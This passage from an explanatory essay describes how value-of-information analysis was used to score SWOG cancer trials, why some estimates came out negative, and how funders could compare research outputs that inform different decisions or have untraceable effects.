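The trials concerned different treatments, so the analysts measured each trial's payoff in dollars. They valued a quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health) at $150,000 and subtracted the costs of care.

| Cancer | New patients a year | Value per patient | Total value, in billions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown primary | 15,400 | $292,360 | $16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
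| Breast | 4,000 | $157,673 | $2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Bladder | 25,900 | $28,422 | $2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic | 10,000 | $13,033 | $0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast | 1,000 | −$6,502 | −$0.033 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast | 1,200 | −$28,497 | −$0.067 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | 4,000 | −$70,840 | −$1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal | 3,000 | −$66,106 | −$1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal | 26,540 | −$14,654 | −$2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

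Eight of the nine scores changed, six of them in the direction of the estimates. Seven of the eight changes were for the worse and most of the estimates were negative, so the directions could often have matched even if the estimates had no influence. Carlson and colleagues found no significant association between the estimates and the changes. The trial with by far the highest estimated value kept its score of 4.00, which tied for the worst. No recommendation changed from approval to rejection or vice versa, though the new order might have mattered if the committee had had a fixed budget.

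The negative values are odd, since information that people are free to ignore can't make their decisions worse. The likely explanation is that doctors would adopt an effective drug even if it cost more than $150,000 per year of healthy life, so a successful trial would lead to spending that the analysts counted as a loss. Investigators complained that they were being penalized for drug prices they couldn't control. The analysts responded with a second set of estimates that excluded treatment costs, and all nine were positive, from $0.13 billion to $16.53 billion.

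Investigators who worked on uncommon cancers objected to the totals, so the committee also saw values per patient. The second and third trials in the table have the same total value, but the breast cancer trial is worth more than five times as much per patient. Both disputes were about what the payoff should include and whose benefit should count, and better estimates of the trials' results wouldn't have settled either.

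Of the 12 committee members who responded at the end, 42% supported making the method part of the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) tested the method for Britain's National Health Service. According to Carlson and colleagues, British committees called the results "interesting and potentially useful" but made the same decisions they would have made without them.

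Most funders still don't use it. Minelli and Baio (2015) write in *Value of Information* that experts and other interested parties mostly set research priorities by subjective consensus. A later survey of trial networks and funders, *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, found that more than two thirds used interpretive approaches and only a small proportion used a purely quantitative one.

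### When the decisions differ

A trial and a review can share a scale because doctors use both to make the same choice, with the same payoff. That payoff could be measured in healthy days, dollars or basis points of existential risk. Policy reports and research years could also share a scale if both informed the same decision, such as a parliament's choice between two rules for AI developers.

If the programmes inform different decisions, the funder needs a common measure of the payoffs. Suppose programme A's research would help hospitals choose treatments, for an expected gain of 300 healthy years, and programme B's reports would help a ministry buy equipment, for an expected saving of $12 million. The two are equally valuable if a healthy year is worth $40,000. At SWOG's figure of $150,000, A's research is worth $45 million, almost four times as much as B's reports. The funder now has to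 compare health with money instead of research years with reports, which may well be easier because many governments already put a dollar value on a healthy year.

The method also requires a list of the options, so it suits research that helps people choose between things they could already do. A year of research that might lead to a new treatment is harder to value, because the analyst would have to guess what the treatment would be, how well it would work and who would use it. Woods and colleagues recommend their version for research that informs the design of health programmes in the near term. SWOG's analysts could not easily extend theirs to trials without a comparison group.

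### Effects that nobody can trace

David Reinstein raised a broader objection in 2023, in a comment on Sempere's comparisons of research documents. He was looking for ways to improve The Unjournal's research ratings. He first rejected multiplying the probability that a finding is true by its value if true, because good research usually reports estimates with a margin of error and doesn't claim to prove anything. He thought research should be judged by how much its new information adds. But a model of how research improves funding and policy decisions, even if someone could build it, would miss the research's effects on other researchers and on decision-makers who are harder to track.

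In principle, the analyst should value every decision that research improves. One might be a researcher's decision to drop a hopeless project after reading a paper, and another might be made by an official who remembers and uses a report five years later. In practice, nobody knows who these people are, so the analyst counts the decisions that can be traced and gives the rest a value of zero.

The evaluator probably misses a different share of each output's effects, since research years work more through other researchers, and policy reports more through officials whom the evaluator can identify. Suppose the effects traced to a report are worth three times those traced to a research year, so *r* seems to be 3 and B wins. If the evaluator has traced three quarters of a report's effects but only a third of a research year's, the true *r* is 3 × (1/3)/(3/4), or about 1.33, and A wins by 32.7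 to 26.

Analysts also tend to assume that people will act on what they learn. If doctors followed the result of the trial in the earlier example only half the time, and otherwise used the new treatment regardless, the trial would be worth 1.4 days per patient instead of 2.8. For a policy report, the chance that anyone acts on it may be the most uncertain number in the calculation.

A funder could correct for both problems by multiplying the value of each output's traceable effects by two factors, one for the effects the funder can't trace and one for the chance that people use the work. Records of past projects might help the funder estimate the chance of use, but the funder would probably have to ask people for their best guess at the factor for untraceable effects.
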